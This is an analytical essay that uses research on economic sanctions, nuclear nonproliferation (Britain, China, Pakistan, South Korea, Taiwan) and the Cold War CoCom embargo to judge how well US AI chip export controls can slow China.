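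Only five of the episodes collected by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott ended after a threat, without sanctions being imposed, and the three scored four of those as complete successes. Two of the five, South Korea and El Salvador, are also among the few successes that Pape accepted.

Drezner needed a larger set of recorded threats. Threats over security are often secret, because targets don't want to admit giving in and senders don't want to admit backing down. But American law requires officials to make formal threats in many disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment. Drezner combined three existing collections covering 195 of these disputes, and counted a case as a success only if the target carried out its promises.

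| Subject of dispute | Ended at the threat stage | Success rate | Sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 42 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for all 195 disputes. The gap in the trade cases could be due to chance, but the other two gaps are statistically significant.

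Tariffs and fishing rules seldom threaten a government's survival. Drezner argues that higher stakes would lower the success rate at both stages without changing the pattern. But in his earlier model, sanctions tend to end in a long deadlock when two rivals expect more conflict and can't divide what they are arguing over. Each fears that a concession now will weaken it in the next dispute. This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, and it describes the contest over AI better than it describes a dispute over fishing.

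The selection effect looks smaller in a broader set of cases. Morgan and Kobayashi used the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) database, which records threats on all subjects, including security. Of the 625 threats they examined, 134 made the target give in at least partly before sanctions were imposed. Senders carried out 285 of the other 491 threats, and 93 of those targets then gave in. These totals give a success rate of 39 per cent for cases that ended without sanctions and 33 per cent for imposed sanctions. Including the cases that ended without sanctions therefore raises the success rate only from 33 to 36 per cent. Private threats are still missing from the data, so the true effect may be larger.

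That overall figure is close to both the original 34 per cent and a later estimate of about 40 per cent. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the later figure as the academic consensus on how often sanctions produce some meaningful change in behaviour.

These averages probably overstate the chance of success against a determined rival. The successes missing from lists of imposed sanctions came from targets that gave in easily. Including them raises the average for sanctions in general, but not the chance that a government that has already decided to hold out will give in.

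Selection also works differently for the AI chip controls, because the United States attached no demand that China could have met to avoid them. The use of these controls is therefore not evidence that China is an unusually stubborn target.

### What makes success more likely

Researchers also disagree about when sanctions work. A factor that looks important in one study often looks irrelevant or harmful in another, partly because the result depends on which other factors are in the statistical model. To address this, *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested every combination of 18 factors from earlier research, using an earlier version of TIES with 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. This took 262,143 regressions, and each factor appeared in 131,072 of them.

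They called a factor robust if its effect had the same direction and was statistically significant in practically every model, and weakly robust if the direction held but the effect was significant in only about half. After removing targets that were not states, they had 842 cases, of which 664 involved a recorded threat before any sanctions and 510 led to sanctions. They counted negotiated settlements as successes, a looser standard than Pape's.

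Only two conditions were robustly associated with better results for senders, for both threatened and imposed sanctions: when the economic cost to the target was major or severe, and when the sender acted through an international institution. The 2022 chip controls don't fit either condition well, because they targeted one sector rather than the whole Chinese economy and the United States imposed them unilaterally.

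The result on costs seems to contradict Pape, who found no significant relationship between a target's economic losses and the success of sanctions. Iraq lost 48 per cent of its national output for over five years without giving in. But Pape's data included so few successes that he had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. TIES includes many more successes, but its coders judge costs from newspapers and histories, and may rate them higher when they know the target gave in. Higher costs probably help sanctions succeed on average, but some governments will bear almost any cost.

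Bapat and colleagues also found that success was less likely when the measures included export restrictions. This result was only weakly robust, both for all cases and for threats alone. For sanctions in force, the direction of the effect depended on the statistical model. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, and three earlier studies had found no significant effect. This is weak evidence that export bans are a poor way to extract concessions, and it doesn't show how well they deny a target what it needs.

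Offers of aid or trade concessions made success more likely overall and at the threat stage, though again the result was only weakly robust. Their effect was unclear once sanctions began. Bapat and colleagues suggest that selection may be the reason, since a target that has already turned down an offer is harder to coerce. Morgan and Kobayashi later found that threats were more likely to succeed if the sender stated clearly what the target had to do.

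Bapat and colleagues found that, across all cases, a long-standing rivalry between sender and target made no systematic difference to whether sanctions worked. This is some evidence against Drezner's model, but they tested each factor's effect separately and did not examine rivals' disputes over something indivisible.

They write that threats were more likely to succeed when the issue was salient, or important, but their conclusion lists less salient issues among the conditions for success. The two statements are hard to reconcile by supposing that one describes threats and the other imposed sanctions, because salience had no clear effect once sanctions began. Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats over the sender's security concerns failed more often, which supports the statement in the conclusion, although they used a narrower measure.

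Bapat and colleagues coded salience by the sender's goal, not by what the target stood to lose. An issue counted as salient if the sender wanted, for example, to contain the target's military behaviour, settle a territorial dispute or improve human rights. Many of these goals would also matter greatly to the target, but the measure can't show how the target's stakes affected its response.

### What happens after sanctions begin

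The bargaining model that Morgan and Kobayashi tested predicts that imposed sanctions should succeed more often when they are expensive for the sender. A weak target has more reason to bluff in such cases, because the sender may back down, so more of the targets that end up under sanctions should be weak. They found no sign of this in their 285 cases. The effect was indistinguishable from zero in the basic model and turned negative when they added other factors. The model did no better when they left out trade disputes, counted negotiated settlements as successes or corrected for selection.

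They suspect that the model is wrong to treat sanctions as a steady cost that stops when the target complies. If sanctions end $3 million of trade a year, firms don't keep losing $3 million every year, because they find new suppliers, move into other business or close. They bear most of the cost while they adjust, and going back to the old arrangements may be just as expensive. A government that would have conceded to avoid sanctions may therefore see little point in conceding once its firms have adjusted.

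Morgan and Kobayashi did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their observation that targets which change course under sanctions tend to do so within months rather than years. Similarly, across Pape's clear and unclear successes, the target gave way after 14 months on average, while cases decided by force took 30 months. The explanation also depends on enforcement, since firms that can evade their own government's sanctions have little need to adjust.

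Governments can also choose who bears the losses from sanctions. Pape notes that under the sanctions on Rhodesia, which a white minority ruled, black people's incomes fell while white people's standard of living rose. A government that protects its supporters in this way faces less pressure than one would expect from the national loss. A government could similarly protect its AI programme by reserving scarce chips for the most important laboratories and letting other users go without.

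A country should take longer to adjust to losing advanced chips than to losing most goods, because so few companies can make the chips or the tools they require. The pressure would therefore last longer than in a typical sanctions case. But as the country made more of its own chips, an offer to lift the controls would be worth less to it, so B in the decision rule would shrink.

### Restrictions that make no demand

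The sanctions record covers attempts to change a target's policy. Pape distinguishes these from what he calls a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary specific critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military capability. He doesn't regard such an embargo as coercive, because it stays in place whatever the target does. The chip controls of October 2022 fit this description closely.

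A success rate from the sanctions literature is therefore a poor guide to whether the controls will slow China down. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott included one category closer to denial, attempts to impair an adversary's military potential. They counted two successes in ten. The successes were the economic campaigns against Germany in the First World War and against Germany and Japan in the Second, when the countries imposing the sanctions were also fighting the targets.

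The record is more relevant to a different policy, in which the United States would offer to lift the controls if China limited its AI programme. Even then, few past cases are comparable. The United States accounts for 42 per cent of the sanctions since 1950 in a Drexel University database (The New York Times, 2022), so there is plenty of evidence about American sanctions. There is much less about targets as powerful as China. Several of the 40 successes that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott claimed involved major powers, including Germany, Japan, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States itself. Of these, Pape accepted only the Soviet Union's release of the six British prisoners.

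## Did denial stop states that wanted nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest historical precedent for denying a state technology that it regards as vital. Several governments have believed that their survival might depend on getting the bomb, and since 1946 states with the technology have tried to keep it from them. The United States has also threatened to withdraw aid or protection from countries that pursued the bomb. Withholding technology failed to stop Britain, China or Pakistan, though it probably slowed them. Threats stopped South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for their defence.

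### Threats that work before a programme begins

Since the late 1970s, US sanctions have generally failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but they have deterred other states from starting one. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) bases this conclusion on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of US sanctions over nuclear programmes, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese cases. Miller extended the argument in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which he debated with Saunders, Coe and colleagues in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (2019).

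Miller argues that a threat of sanctions deters when it is believable and the state depends heavily on the United States. He counts trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country as sources of dependence. The threat became believable in the mid-1970s, when Congress began to write penalties into law. The Symington Amendment of 1976, for example, ended most US aid to any country that traded in uranium enrichment technology without international safeguards. In Schelling's terms, this strengthened the American commitment, because a president who wanted to overlook a violation now had to justify a waiver.

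Sanctions rarely stopped nuclear programmes that had already started, but they may have deterred other states from starting one. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers of Miller's book, takes from it a figure of three successes in 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002. Miller also found that, after 1976, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This held when he accounted for membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire such weapons.

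An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 20 governments would like a bomb, and 12 of them rely on American protection. All 12 foresee the penalty and never start a weapons programme. The other eight start one, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. A list of imposed sanctions would show one success in eight, although the policy had stopped 13 governments out of 20. The gap in the record is larger here than in Drezner's trade disputes. Governments that gave in early in those disputes left a record of the threat, but a government that reads the law and drops the idea may leave none.

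The pattern over time fits this account. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards. In *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, Highsmith (2023) writes that the United States has not had to punish a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998.

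It is still hard to know how many states the threat deterred, because some never wanted a bomb. States that depend on the United States also tend to have its protection, so they have less need for a bomb. Miller partly answers this objection by comparing the periods before and after 1976, since American protection existed in both periods but the automatic penalties existed only in the second.

The NPT also came into force in 1970, and a few years later the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Miller argues that the treaty was not enough by itself, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976. He also doubts that export restrictions, which applied to everyone, would have discouraged only countries aligned with the United States. No firmly aligned country has started a programme since the late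 1970s, while several other countries have.

This is a good argument about which states were deterred, but there is less direct evidence about why. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that Miller mostly infers whether a government believed a threat from whether it complied. But a government might believe the threat and still defy it, for domestic reasons or because it thinks it can hide the programme. Miller accepts that his book would have been stronger with more documents from inside the target governments.

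### Three programmes that survived a cut-off

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing the explosive material as the hardest step in building a bomb. A country can make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant, or it can enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of the rare form that sustains an explosion. Governments that wanted to stop a programme therefore tried to withhold reactors, reprocessing plants, enrichment equipment and the knowledge of how to use them.

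Britain was the first country to lose access to American nuclear weapons information. British scientists had worked on the American wartime bomb project, and the United States had promised to continue the partnership. But in August 1946, the McMahon Act barred Americans from sharing such information with other countries. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, treat this as an early American attempt to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, even to an ally.

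That October, according to an official who was present, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told a cabinet committee that Britain must have the bomb whatever it cost, with a Union Jack on top. A small group of ministers secretly approved the project in January 1947, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, about six years after the act. Britain would probably have done this sooner with American help, but the act could not take away what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their bombs.

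The United States then rewarded Britain for succeeding. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress relaxed the law and the two governments resumed nuclear cooperation. In the decision rule, the benefit of stopping (B) includes only what the rival would not get by continuing. The partnership therefore does not count, because Britain regained it by continuing its weapons programme.

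China lost Soviet help halfway through its nuclear weapons programme. In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make one, but on 20 June 1959 Soviet leaders wrote that they would deliver neither, and in the summer of 1960 they recalled their experts. Mao Zedong had told colleagues in 1956 that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. By the time the experts left, China was in a famine that would kill tens of millions of people. Some officials wanted to slow the weapons programme to save money, but Foreign Minister Chen Yi argued for continuing even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers.

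In 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai told those in charge to start from scratch and allow eight years. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, five years and four months after the Soviet letter. The project's code name, 596, referred to the year and month of that letter.

China's spending on the bomb during a famine is better evidence of its resolve than anything its leaders said in public. The Soviet decision to withhold a sample bomb and its technical data probably delayed the programme, since they would have saved Chinese scientists some of the design work, but the length of the delay is harder to judge. Soviet engineers had already trained Chinese staff and supplied much of the equipment for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which made the uranium for the first test. China therefore shows what a determined government can do when denial comes late, but it is a poorer guide to what would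 have happened without any Soviet help.

Several countries withheld nuclear cooperation or aid from Pakistan. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, said that Pakistanis would eat grass if they had to in order to match an Indian bomb. He became the country's leader after it lost a war to India in 1971, and launched a weapons programme the following month. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan in 1976, and in 1978, after years of American pressure, France withdrew from a contract to build a reprocessing plant there. The United States suspended aid in 1977 over the French plant, briefly resumed it, and suspended it again in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work.

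By the time France withdrew, Pakistan had another route to a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked on uranium centrifuges for a Dutch contractor, had come home in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. He bought parts from Western firms, including some parts that no export list yet covered. By most estimates, Pakistan could assemble a bomb by the mid-1980s, about a dozen years after Bhutto's decision. It tested several in 1998. The restrictions on reprocessing mattered less because they covered only the plutonium route, and Pakistan could enrich uranium instead.

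American pressure also weakened when Washington needed Pakistan's help. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the Carter and Reagan administrations tolerated the nuclear programme and offered Pakistan military aid. Jayita Sarkar, a historian in the roundtable, argues that such exceptions make American policy look selective, whatever officials intended. Miller thinks the policy still changed meaningfully after 1964, since Washington threatened and punished would-be nuclear states, including its own allies, much more often than before.

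Andrew Coe, who also reviewed the book, argues that American offers of rewards failed in Pakistan and France because both governments expected to get the rewards whether or not they stopped their weapons programmes. Miller thinks a bigger offer to Pakistan, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. These views are compatible. Pakistan wanted protection from India, and to work, an American promise of it would have had to be both valuable and conditional on giving up the bomb.

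### Why South Korea and Taiwan stopped

South Korea's President Park Chung-hee began exploring nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Park told American journalists in 1975 that South Korea would build its own bomb if it lost the protection of American nuclear weapons. That winter, US officials warned Seoul that the French plant would put the whole relationship at risk, including financing for South Korean power reactors. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Pape counted this cancellation among his five sanctions successes.

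Taiwan began moving towards a bomb after China's 1964 test, according to a passage by Miller quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014). It bought a research reactor from Canada and looked for ways to extract plutonium from the fuel. In September 1976, under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised not to reprocess fuel. American officials found signs that the work was continuing and forced Taiwan to restrict it the next year, but Taiwanese scientists resumed secret research in the 1980s. The programme ended only in 1988, after a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States and Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor.

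The stakes were high for both governments, since each faced a larger or better-armed enemy that claimed its territory, so stakes alone do not explain their decisions. They stopped because they wanted the bomb for protection, and the United States already provided more protection than a few bombs could. Continuing would have made them less safe, at least until they had a working arsenal. In the decision rule, B could exceed even a large V because both measured protection.

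Both governments had also started before Congress made the penalties automatic. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller argues that a threat can stop a running programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. In his book, he adds a second possibility, that sanctions prove more painful than the state expected. His example is Iraq, which many countries sanctioned at once in the 1990s.

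Taiwan's repeated attempts show how much the outcome depended on assurance. Macdonald suggests that its leaders may have believed the American threats but carried on because they expected the United States to abandon them anyway. They had some reason to fear this, since the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979. Miller later gave the same problem more weight in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a CNAS commentary. He noted that Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, yet the sanctions remained and the United States invaded in 2003.

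A study from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that a civilian nuclear industry can give outsiders more leverage, because sanctions can cripple a country's power supply as well as its weapons work. It warns that this leverage shrinks as the American nuclear industry loses its place in the world market. South Korea, which gave way in 1976, needed American reactors and loans. A country with several other suppliers would have had less reason to do so.

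### How much delay do supply controls cause?

South Korea and Taiwan stopped pursuing nuclear weapons mainly because of pressure on their governments. Technology controls are meant to work even when such pressure fails, so a fair test is how long they can delay a state that is determined to build the weapons.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that states can no longer rely on export controls to prevent a bomb, because of the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The Oak Ridge plant that enriched uranium in the Second World War instead used gaseous diffusion, which pushes a uranium gas through porous barriers. At its wartime peak it employed about 12,000 people, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen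 technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

In 1960 the US Secretary of State and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission tried to persuade Western European governments to put new centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Another collection, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, shows that the commission's own staff thought secrecy could slow the spread of only the latest advances, because the earlier work was already public.

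The commission then paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to find out how hard the machines were to build. The company's team, which never had more than 15 people, started from a Soviet design. Kemp reports, and the National Security Archive repeats, that within 15 months the team had learned to make every component itself and had run a set of linked centrifuges at 80 per cent efficiency.

Kemp also examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges. He concludes that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could restrict. According to MIT News, existing policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. He therefore wants governments to put more effort into reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons and to rely less on restricting what they can buy.

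This evidence shows that many countries could build a centrifuge, but not how quickly they would do it. Union Carbide's engineers could draw on American industry, and the set of centrifuges they got working was far smaller than a weapons plant. An earlier study by the same company had identified linking large numbers of machines as a major obstacle. A less experienced government could take many years over steps that a skilled team finished in months.

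Iraq's programme in the 1980s suggests that imports saved a great deal of time. exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports* describes a plan to buy components for 50 centrifuges from European companies, and materials and parts for a few thousand more. Foreign experts helped the Iraqis get their designs. The Iraqis knew that some of the parts might become obsolete as the design improved, but worried more that they would be unable to buy them later. A state that could easily have made everything at home would have had little reason to take that risk. Wood and colleagues describe how Pakistan also began with a Dutch design, and how the technology then passed from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kemp could answer that these governments imported parts for convenience and would have managed without them. Because they were able to import, their history doesn't show what they would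 have done under a complete ban.

Scholars also disagree about how well the controls worked. Miller lists seven countries, including Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and Brazil, that obtained enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980, but he finds no clear case of a European government backing such a transfer after that. Sarkar argues that the United States struggled to control nuclear trade throughout the 1970s and 1980s, because much of the equipment had civilian uses and exporters wanted the business. Both can be right, since governments may have stopped selling whole plants while private firms went on selling parts, such as the centrifuge components that Iraq bought.

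The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated that successful nuclear weapons projects launched before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those launched afterwards took about 17. Export controls may explain part of the difference, since suppliers tightened their rules during the second period. But Hymans attributes most of it to bad management, especially by rulers who interfered with their scientists. The later programmes also tended to be in countries with weaker industries. Export controls probably made these problems worse, because a badly run project copes less well with missing parts, but there are too few successful programmes to say how many of the extra years the controls caused.

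China and Britain both had capable scientists and firm political support, and each took five to seven years to build a bomb after losing its partner's help. That may be a better guide to how long a well-run programme in a large country would take than the average for later programmes.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record gives little reason to expect chip controls to deter China. Sanctions, once imposed, have seldom stopped a nuclear programme that had already started, and China's AI programme was well under way when the United States imposed its chip controls in 2022. South Korea and Taiwan were exceptions because the United States defended them. It can't offer China the same protection, since China has no American troops or military aid to lose and its leaders regard the United States as one of the main threats to their security.

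Miller's theory of leverage concerns a state that values something else the sender provides, such as protection or aid, more than it values the bomb. China's dependence on American technology for its best AI chips does not give Washington this leverage, because China needs that technology for the AI programme itself. After the October 2022 rules withheld it, Washington's only remaining leverage was an offer to restore the supply, which would help China build the AI that the controls were meant to hold back. The shock of the controls also could not have worked as unexpected sanctions did on Iraq, because no demand came with them.

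Anderson and colleagues argue that American pressure over nuclear weapons depends on the United States being stronger than both the target and anyone else who might help it. Iran, for example, could keep selling oil to China under American sanctions. China is even harder to isolate. Its share of world output, adjusted for price differences, rose from 3.2 per cent in 1990 to 19 per cent in 2021, while the American share fell from 20 to 16 per cent.

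Miller's findings are more encouraging about countries that do depend on Washington. A Gulf state that hosts American troops and wants American chips has good reason not to build a data centre for a banned Chinese company. Threats against such countries could help deny China computing power, even if nothing deters China itself.

The analogy is a weaker guide to what denial can achieve, because building a nuclear bomb means crossing a threshold. Once China had tested one in 1964, its opponents had to reckon with a Chinese bomb, and by then it made little difference whether Soviet help would have produced it two years earlier. More and better weapons still mattered, but an older bomb still works after another country builds a newer one.

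An AI lead is relative, and a country must keep increasing its computing power to maintain it. Suppose two countries each double their computing power every year and one is two years behind. The lagging country has a quarter of the leader's computing power now and will still have a quarter in ten years if the lag remains. Its disadvantage lasts as long as the lag does, unlike a two-year delay to a bomb programme, which ends after two years.

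Stockpiled AI chips also lose their value faster than stockpiled centrifuge parts. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can supply ten bombs in ten years. If a country buys enough AI chips to match the leader today and then buys no more, it will have one-eighth of the leader's computing power after three years, assuming the leader's doubles every year. Iraq accepted the risk that its centrifuge parts would become obsolete, but a country that stockpiles AI chips can be almost certain that they will.

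The same need for new chips makes the controls harder to maintain. France could stop Pakistan's reprocessing plant with one decision, but the United States has to keep its chip controls working against every new product, smuggler and foreign data centre. China also gets another chance each year to improve its own chips. If it closes part of the gap, the earlier delay no longer protects the American lead.

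Nuclear history is also a better guide to some uses of AI than to others. A government may care about reaching a fixed capability, such as a model good enough to find serious flaws in an enemy's software. That is a threshold, like the bomb, and it becomes cheaper to reach as methods improve, much as enrichment became cheaper between Oak Ridge and the 1960s centrifuge. Controls could then delay China without stopping it. If a government cares instead about having stronger systems than its rival at a given moment, even a short lag could be valuable, especially if the leader used it to gain an advantage that the follower could not later undo.

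Kemp's argument about simple technology does not apply directly to chipmaking. A small team could build a centrifuge in the 1960s, but no small team can build a modern chip factory or the machines inside it. Chipmaking is closer to Oak Ridge in that respect, so denial has a better chance of working. It could still fail if another route is good enough, as centrifuges were for Pakistan after France withheld the reprocessing plant. China might link more of its own weaker chips or find ways to train models with less computing power.

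## What happened when earlier great powers were cut off from vital supplies?

Two earlier embargoes resemble the chip controls more closely than the nuclear cases do, because each targeted a great power and covered goods that mattered to its whole economy. Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years. The Soviet Union stayed behind in computing but never stopped trying to catch up. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

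### How the Western embargo worked

From about 1950 until 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. Each government then licensed its own exporters. A related body, ChinCom, covered China, and its rules were stricter after China entered the Korean War.

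A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception, arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or would probably stay in civilian use. During the East–West thaw of the 1970s, members made thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance.

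CoCom began restricting computer sales in 1958. In an article about Washington's 1977 decision to block the sale of a $13 million computer, Time reported that Western experts put Soviet computing three to ten years behind American. A Defense Department task force had argued in the 1976 Bucy report that knowing how to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product itself. American officials widened the controls accordingly, but were slow to drop items that anyone could buy. CoCom did not stop restricting most personal computers until 1990.

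The system was weakest once goods had left the seller's country. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, point out that of its 17 members, only the United States controlled re-exports. A European firm could therefore legally sell a machine to a buyer in a neutral country, who could then send it on to Moscow.

### Copying, buying and stealing

Soviet engineers copied many of the computers they could not buy. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment since declassified, describes a family of Soviet-bloc mainframes called Ryad, based on IBM's System/360 and System/370. Copying reduced the research needed and gave users access to IBM's software, but it took years. The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to work out the design of an American microprocessor, and a factory then had to learn to make it. The Ryad machines reached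 customers seven to eight years after the IBM models.

Soviet buyers sometimes acquired a whole factory. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan that made plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. The firm had stopped making this kind of memory itself that year. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. According to the CIA's information, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metal, not the Japanese equipment.

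The Soviet Union also stole technology on a large scale. Its Military Industrial Commission listed what it wanted, and the intelligence services tried to obtain it. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), they met more than 3,500 requests for hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, and about 70 per cent of the items they acquired were under export control. Other goods arrived through front companies and third countries. By 1990, most successful acquisitions came through either these diversions or legal purchases outside CoCom.

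Soviet organisations often wasted what they obtained. Galeev and Sastry, citing Soviet archives, describe ministries and intelligence departments bidding against each other for the same equipment. A truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

Estimates of the gap in computing and chips vary widely. The table includes Defense Department figures that Lind and Mastanduno report and a 1986 CIA estimate that Merton gives in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

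| Date | Estimate by | Technology | American lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | US Defense Department | Microelectronics | 10–12 |
| 1977 | Time | Computers | 3–10 |
| Late 1984 | CIA | Memory chips | 3–5 |
| Late 1984 | CIA | Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| Late 1984 | CIA | Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Late 1984 | CIA | High-performance disk drives | About 10 |
| Mid-1980s | US Defense Department | Microelectronics | 4–6 |
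| 1986 | CIA, in Merton | Semiconductor industry | 8–9 |
| 1990 | National Academies | Most key military technologies | At least 5–10 |

The CIA's 1984 figures measure the Soviet lag by comparing the dates on which similar American and Soviet products first reached a customer. This understates the lag, because it ignores how many machines Soviet factories made and how well the machines worked. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years to the lag in mainframes. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that.

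Differences of this kind may explain why estimates of the chip gap in the mid-1980s range from three to nine years. The Defense Department's figures also warrant some caution, because the department was pressing for tighter controls when it attributed the narrowing gap to Soviet acquisition of Western technology. The CIA, meanwhile, expected the American lead in computing to grow by one to three years by 1986.

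### Toshiba–Kongsberg and the lessons for China

The most notorious breach of the embargo came in the early 1980s, when Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union several milling machines that could cut along nine axes. The Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. CoCom banned the sale of such equipment. The companies shipped it directly instead of using the usual route through a third country. Japan's trade ministry recorded the machines as older, permitted models, and Norway's recorded the controls as spare parts for a civilian facility.

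A Leningrad shipyard used Toshiba's machines to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. The company had earlier refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were supplying similar equipment. The sale became a public scandal in 1987. The following year Congress passed a law that would bar companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years.

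Toshiba's machines had cost $17 million. A widely quoted estimate put the damage to the United States at $30 billion, but Merton, an American diplomat, notes that it rested mainly on an exaggerated claim that the US Navy would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. Even if the damage was far smaller, a few machine tools had given the Soviet navy a benefit that could last for years. Smuggled AI chips lose their value much faster, but chipmaking tools are more like Toshiba's machines, since a factory can use one to produce chips for years.

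One of three lessons Lind and Mastanduno draw from CoCom is that narrow controls tend to spread, because civilian technology also supports armed forces, presidents want to punish a rival's behaviour, and legislators attack officials who seem too lenient. When trucks from a factory with Western equipment turned up in the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, industrial machinery that had seemed harmless became a political issue. The chip controls have also grown. In December 2024 the Biden administration added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and 24 types of chipmaking tool. Lind and Mastanduno expect a longer list to be harder to enforce and less acceptable to allies, but several of the additions closed gaps that had made the earlier rules easy to avoid.

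They also conclude that CoCom failed to keep key technologies out of the Soviet Union, and that China is better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains. Chinese firms compete abroad, work with foreign suppliers and have repeatedly turned imported technology into successful industries, including solar panels and batteries. Soviet factory managers, by contrast, answered to central planners and could miss their production quotas if they stopped to introduce something new.

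Export controls can also strain alliances. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their firms to honour their contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 per cent of CoCom members' total trade. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so a similar dispute would cost them much more.

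### Did the embargo cause the Soviet lag?

Other writers give the embargo much more credit. The Jamestown Foundation (2023), a Washington research institute, argues that export controls were critical to winning the Cold War, and perhaps the key factor alongside NATO. It says visitors to Russia after the Berlin Wall fell found a society that looked more like early-1950s America. Asia Times (2022) traces Russia's failure in microelectronics to the controls of the 1980s and points to the foreign chips in Russian equipment destroyed in Ukraine. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom essentially worked, though they later call its results mixed.

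These observations show that Russia fell behind, but not that the embargo was the cause. CoCom closed in 1994, and Russia still couldn't make advanced chips almost thirty years later. If the embargo had been the main obstacle, the gap should have narrowed once it ended. This is imperfect evidence, because the Russian economy collapsed in the 1990s, and a chip industry that is already far behind may never win enough customers to catch up.

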